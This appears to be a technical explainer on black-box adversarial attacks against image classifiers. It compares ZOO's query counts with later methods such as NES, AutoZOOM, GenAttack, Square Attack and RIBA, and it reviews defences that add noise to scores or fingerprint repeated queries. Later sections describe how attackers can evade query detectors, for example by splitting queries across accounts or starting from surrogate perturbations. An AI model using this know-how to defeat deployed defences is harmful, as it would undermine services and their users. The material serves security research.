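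The attack would take longer against a remote service than it did in the paper. The full bagel run took about 260 minutes, or 3 milliseconds per query, because the graphics processor evaluated each round's 256 images together. Alzantot and colleagues note that an attacker of a real system would have to send queries one after another. At a tenth of a second per query, the run's 5.12 million queries would take about six days.

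### Two re-measurements that disagree

In 2018, two groups measured ZOO's query counts as a baseline for faster attacks of their own. *AutoZOOM*, by Tu, Ting and colleagues, found that ZOO needed tens of thousands of queries on small images, whereas Alzantot and colleagues found that it needed about two million. Both groups used the public ZOO code and included co-authors of the ZOO paper (four of the five, in the case of *AutoZOOM*), so neither is likely to have misunderstood the method.

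| Targeted attacks | Tu and colleagues | Alzantot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | mean 35,738; 99.4% success | median 2,118,222; 98% success |
| CIFAR-10 | mean 25,538; 97% success | median 2,064,798; 93.3% success |
| ImageNet | mean 2,226,405; 76% success | median 2,611,456; 18% success |
| Attacks per small dataset | 450 (50 images, 9 targets each) | 1,000 (one random target each) |
| Attacks on ImageNet | 50 | 100 |

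The difference between means and medians does not explain the gap. A few very slow attacks would raise a mean more than a median, but here the medians are higher.

**Where the count stops** is probably the main reason. Tu and colleagues counted queries up to the first successful image. Alzantot and colleagues do not state where their count ends, but they configured ZOO as in the original experiments. On CIFAR-10, that means nine searches over c with 1,000 rounds each:

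9 × 1,000 × 256 = 2,304,000 queries

The median reported by Alzantot and colleagues is 90% of this, and early stopping could account for the rest, which suggests that they counted whole runs. If 2,064,798 were instead the count to first success, the typical attack would have failed in the first eight searches, which can use at most 2,048,000 queries, and then succeeded on the ninth. That is hard to believe. The MNIST median fits this explanation less well, since the original settings allow up to 6.9 million queries there. Either most runs stalled early or they also used 1,000 rounds per search on MNIST.

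**The search over c** also differed. Tu and colleagues made a single run of 1,000 rounds. After every 100 rounds, they multiplied c by ten if the attack had never succeeded and halved it otherwise. The starting value greatly affected the query counts. Those in the table are for a starting value of 0.1, the slowest of the three they tried. Starting at 10 reduced the means to 13,325 on MNIST and 10,015 on CIFAR-10, with somewhat more distortion in the first successful image.

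Tu and colleagues' tests used a smaller attack space of 196 coordinates on MNIST and 192 on CIFAR-10, so one round of 128 updates covered about two thirds of it. The original settings use all 784 and 3,072 coordinates, so on CIFAR-10 ZOO needs 24 rounds just to visit each coordinate once.

**Distortion limits** probably explain little of the gap. When Tu and colleagues also required the distortion to fall below a fixed threshold, the mean number of queries rose to 47,343 on MNIST and hardly changed on CIFAR-10. Alzantot and colleagues set L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets, but they chose these to match the mean distortion of ZOO's successes and describe them as settings for their own attack. They probably didn't apply the limits to ZOO, because that would have rejected many of its images, and its success rate on MNIST was 98%.

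On ImageNet, the query counts nearly agree, but the success rates differ. Alzantot and colleagues' median query count equals 10,201 rounds, about half of the 20,000 in the original targeted run. Their mean running time of 2.25 hours fits this, because it corresponds to about 10,400 rounds at the speed Chen and colleagues reported with the same model of graphics card. So this median does not represent full 20,000-round runs, regardless of what they counted on the small images.

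A likely reason for the gap between 76% and 18% is the coefficient c, which the original settings fix at 10 on ImageNet. Tu and colleagues also started at 10, but multiplied c by ten after every 1,000 rounds without a success, so after a few thousand rounds distortion had little weight in the attack's objective. They also took all their photographs from ten classes and used the same ten as target labels, which may have made the task easier or harder. Neither group tested these factors separately. The small attack space does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because Tu and colleagues reached 76% using a 32 × 32 × 3 space throughout.

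For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found that ZOO used a mean of 271,628 queries and succeeded 94% of the time. This is close to what the original paper's limit of 384,000 queries and success rate of 88.9% would suggest.

The counts cover only successful attacks, but an attacker also uses queries on failed ones. If every failed targeted attack on ImageNet used the full 5.12 million queries, the attacker would need an average of about 3.8 million queries per success at Tu and colleagues' success rate, and roughly 26 million at Alzantot and colleagues' rate.

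## What later attacks and defences kept and changed

Later attacks kept ZOO's premise that confidence scores are enough to guide a search, and many kept its loss. They changed its practice of measuring one coordinate at a time, which uses most of the queries.

### Probing every coordinate at once

In 2018, two groups replaced single-coordinate probes with random directions. A direction u is a list of random numbers, one per coordinate, and the attacker changes the whole image along it. Ilyas and colleagues query the network on both sides of the current image for each of n directions and average the results:

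ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the target class's confidence score, σ sets the size of the probe, and the numbers in each uᵢ come from a normal distribution. Directions that raise the score strongly get a large weight in the average. The attack, called NES after "natural evolutionary strategies", then moves every coordinate by a fixed step according to the sign of its estimate, keeping each within 0.05 of its original value. On Inception-v3, NES succeeded in 99.2% of 1,000 targeted attacks, with a median of 11,550 queries.

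AutoZOOM, the attack that Tu and colleagues compared with ZOO, uses a one-sided version:

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

Here f is ZOO's whole objective, u has length 1, β is the size of the probe and b is a scaling constant. Averaging over q directions takes q + 1 queries. AutoZOOM uses a single direction per round until the attack first succeeds, then can average several to reduce the distortion. The benefit of averaging levelled off at q = 4.

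In an attack space of 3,072 coordinates, an estimate from one random direction captures on average only 1/3,072 of the gradient's squared length. The exact slope along one coordinate, which also takes two queries, captures the same share on average, so random directions do not give more information per query. Their advantage probably comes from how the attack uses the estimate, although Tu and colleagues do not explain it this way. ADAM's first update moves each coordinate by the full step η, however small or uncertain its slope, and the sign steps in NES do this at every update.

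A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose all 3,072 slopes have the same size a:

- **ZOO** spends 256 queries and moves 128 coordinates by η, all in the right direction. The loss falls by 128ηa.
- **A random direction** takes two queries and moves all 3,072 coordinates by η. Only about 50.6% move the right way, but that is still 35 more than move the wrong way, so the loss falls by about 35ηa. Repeating this 128 times uses 256 queries and lowers the loss by about 4,500ηa.

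The random directions give about 35 times as much progress for the same number of queries, but they also distort the image more, because the many wrong moves change it without helping.

The measurements fit this account. With bilinear resizing, AutoZOOM succeeded in all 50 targeted attacks on Inception-v3 after a mean of 14,229 queries, compared with 2.2 million for ZOO. Both attacks searched the same small space with the same objective and initial ADAM step size, so dimension reduction does not explain the gap. AutoZOOM's distortion at first success was about three times ZOO's. Dimension reduction still helped AutoZOOM, which did not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries when it searched the full-size image.

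### Searching without slopes

GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, drops the gradient estimate. It keeps a population of six altered images and scores each one by the log of the target class's probability minus the log of the other classes' combined probability. Higher-scoring images are more likely to become parents. Each child takes each coordinate from one of its two parents, and the attack then adds some random noise. The highest-scoring image always survives to the next round.

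On ImageNet, GenAttack evolves a 96 × 96 perturbation and scales it up. It succeeded in all 100 targeted attacks, with a median of 11,081 queries. Without this smaller search space and an adaptive mutation rate, the median was 97,493. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, with a median of 804 queries.

Square Attack is simpler still. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the maximum allowed amount, ε. The attack then repeats three steps:

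1. Pick a square at a random position. On a 299 × 299 image the first squares are about 67 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller.
2. In each colour channel, choose at random whether to shift the square up or down, and clip the result so that no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε.
3. Query the network once. Keep the change if the loss fell, and discard it otherwise.

Shape matters because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. A solid square can completely cover many of these patches, which the same number of scattered pixels cannot do. On another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, changing squares in one colour at a time took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for scattered pixels with independent signs.

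The table compares targeted attacks on Inception-v3. The ZOO row uses Tu and colleagues' measurement.

| Attack | Success | Queries | Control of distortion |
|---|---:|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | mean 2,226,405 | minimizes L2 |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 100% | mean 14,229 | minimizes L2 |
| NES | 99.2% | median 11,550 | L-infinity at most 0.05 |
| GenAttack | 100% | median 11,081 | L-infinity at most 0.05 |
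| Square Attack | 100% | mean 4,584; median 2,859 | L-infinity at most 0.05 |

NES and GenAttack need nearly the same number of queries although only NES estimates a gradient, so avoiding gradient estimation did not by itself save queries. The large savings over ZOO came from changing the whole image at once, and Square Attack saved more by using changes that suit the network.

Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries. In its original tests on Inception-v3, Square Attack, a 2019 method, succeeded 99.7% of the time with a mean of 197 queries and a median of 24. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, repeated the comparison at the German Aerospace Center in September 2026. On 1,000 photographs, with the same network and L-infinity limit of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with a mean of 221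 queries and a median of 31. Their own new attack, RIBA, succeeded 99.2% of the time but needed more queries, with a mean of 239 and a median of 66.

RIBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack on difficult pictures, with a mean of 2,069 against 2,779 on the hardest 5% for each attack. On a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters over it, RIBA's median query count was lower than Square Attack's (79 against 102), but its mean was higher (311 against 204). Krone and colleagues suggest that the opening stripes work less well on the transformer because they were designed for convolutional networks.

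These counts are not directly comparable with ZOO's mean of about 270,000 queries for untargeted attacks, because ZOO minimises the change to the image, while Square Attack uses nearly all the change it is allowed. Shifting every coordinate of an Inception-v3 image by 0.05 gives an L2 distortion of about 26, more than 20 times the mean of 1.20 in the original ZOO experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that changes of this size are visible.

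Their L2 version is a closer comparison with ZOO. With the distortion capped at 5, it succeeded in 92.9% of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 after a mean of 1,100 queries. That is still about 250 times fewer queries than ZOO needed, but with roughly four times the distortion.

### What survived

ZOO's log loss has lasted longer than its gradient estimator. RIBA scores each perturbation with the negative of ZOO's untargeted loss. When Krone and colleagues tested the logarithm separately on CIFAR-10, RIBA needed an average of 107 queries with it and 579 without it. They dropped κ, ZOO's confidence margin, because RIBA stops at the first success.

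Like ZOO, RIBA searches for a 32 × 32 × 3 perturbation and enlarges it to fit an ImageNet photograph. Its search differs in using a small network, called a critic, that learns from past queries to predict the score of any perturbation. The critic is in effect a tiny surrogate that the attacker trains for one picture and then discards. RIBA uses the critic's predictions to update its choice of perturbations 120 times for every query to the target.

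Andriushchenko and colleagues dropped the loss for targeted attacks because they found that the margin between the target class and the highest-scoring other class made Square Attack slower. They suspect that the highest-scoring other class keeps changing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so successive changes to the image cancel each other out. They switched to cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which takes all the other classes into account.

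Zeroth-order estimation has also spread beyond classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (August 2026) applies it to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads a page and returns only text. The attack measures how similar the new text is to the original and estimates its slope along four random directions per round, instead of one coordinate at a time.

The attack has not yet worked in formal tests. None of the nine pages tested met the paper's threshold for success, and attempts to make the model output chosen text also failed. The tests allowed only 181 queries per page, fewer than ZOO uses in a single round, so a longer attack might still succeed.

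### Surrogates as starting points

ZOO's full title advertises an attack "without training substitute models". Later work found that a surrogate can be useful even when its adversarial examples fail to transfer. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, tested three ways of combining surrogates with queries:

- **Starting point.** The attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate and, if it fails on the target, starts the query attack from that image instead of the original.
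- **Retraining.** The attacker uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate.
- **Guidance.** The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to improve the estimate of the target's gradient.

Only the first was generally useful, reducing the mean number of queries by more than 75% on normally trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The third failed because the gradients of the two models were almost at right angles, even on these small datasets. On ImageNet, transfer alone succeeded in 3.4% of targeted attacks and the combination in nearly all. Most of that increase came from the query attack, since such attacks already succeeded almost 100% of the time on their own.

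The surrogate no longer has to resemble the target, either. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public model that matches images with descriptions, and the names of the target's classes to compute one perturbation to add to many different pictures. They then used this perturbation as the starting point for the Sign Flip Attack, which needs only the target's labels.

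On an ImageNet network, with changes of up to 16 grey levels, a good starting point reduced the mean number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700.

### Defences that alter the scores

A service can make these attacks harder by changing the scores it returns. ZOO is especially sensitive to this because it compares two nearly equal numbers. If the true slope is 1, its two probes give losses that differ by only 0.0002. If the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each loss value, the typical error in the slope estimate is about 7, far larger than the slope itself. An ordinary user would hardly notice the change in the scores.

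An attacker can average the answers to repeated queries, as Park and colleagues allowed in their tests of noisy scores. Averaging n answers divides the noise by √n, so reducing the error in this example from 7 to 1 takes about 50 times as many queries. Repeating the same query does not help if the service always returns the same noise for the same image.

Logit scaling, a "dashed-line" defence and gradient confusion, all described in papers from 2026, are also meant to mislead the attacker through the returned scores. To illustrate how such a change can work, suppose Inception-v3 multiplied all its logits by 10. The picture it labels "bagel" would keep that label, but the probability of "grand piano", ZOO's target, would fall to about 10⁻⁵², too small for a single-precision number. The attacker would receive a zero, which makes the log loss useless, just as rounding does.

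This protection would also make the scores less useful to honest users. The bagel's score would rise from 97% to practically 100%, and a user could no longer tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. The defence would be weaker against an untargeted attack, because the runner-up's score may remain large enough to read. An attacker who knew the factor could then divide the log scores by 10 and recover the original differences.

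Adding noise to a model's scores is less effective against attacks that make large changes to the input and check only whether the loss fell. To disrupt these attacks, the noise must be large enough to reverse that comparison, which also makes the scores less useful to other users.

A defence can therefore look strong merely because it was tested with an attack that relies on gradients. MNIST networks trained with clean logit pairing still classified 33% of images correctly against Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, but only 6% against Square Attack, which does not. For networks trained with logit squeezing, the figures were 37% and 3%.

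Alzantot and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet when they tested a network trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. ZOO succeeded in 6% of targeted attacks against it, while GenAttack succeeded in 95%, using a median of 21,966 queries. GenAttack also succeeded in 95% of attacks against reduced bit depth and 89% against JPEG compression, the two defences that had stopped ZOO almost completely. For JPEG, however, Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.15, three times the usual limit.

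Randomizing the input had more effect. One defence drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. GenAttack averaged the network's outputs over 32 queries for each candidate image and still succeeded in 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 0.15. However, it needed a median of about 188,000 queries. The defence also cut the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 80% to 40% when the network had not been retrained for it.

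### Defences that recognize the queries

The other main approach is to monitor the sequence of queries instead of the answer to each one. A query attack sends many versions of one picture, while most users send different pictures. The service can store a compact fingerprint of each recent image, compare new images with these fingerprints, and block or mislead an account that sends too many close matches. ZOO is easy to detect this way because its first round already contains 256 almost identical images.

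By June 2026, researchers reported detecting attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Such a detector would stop ZOO during its first round and would interrupt a typical targeted attack by any of the methods in the table above. Some untargeted attacks could succeed before detection. Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 was 24 to 31 queries, so more than half of its successes could come before the 45th query. On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues measured a median of 67, so a limit of 20 would stop most of these attacks. These figures come from separate experiments, and the detector may need more or fewer queries to catch a particular attack.

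Honest users sometimes send similar images too, such as frames from a video or several shots of the same product. A strict similarity threshold blocks some of these users, while a loose one allows attackers more queries. The service must also store information about users' pictures, and the comparisons take time.

Attackers can respond by dividing their queries among accounts, but this works only if the service keeps separate records for each account. They can also make successive images less alike, which makes estimates less accurate and usually raises the number of queries. A surrogate may help more, because it shortens the sequence the detector has to recognize. Half of Xu and colleagues' images needed 12 queries or fewer, which is below both reported detection points.

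Neither approach makes the network itself harder to fool. Adversarial training is meant to do that by including adversarial examples in the training data. Krone and colleagues used RIBA to attack one of the strongest such networks for CIFAR-10, on 100 images that the network had classified correctly. RIBA fooled it on 18% of them, the same share as a white-box attack with exact gradients. Both attacks were limited to 10,000 steps.
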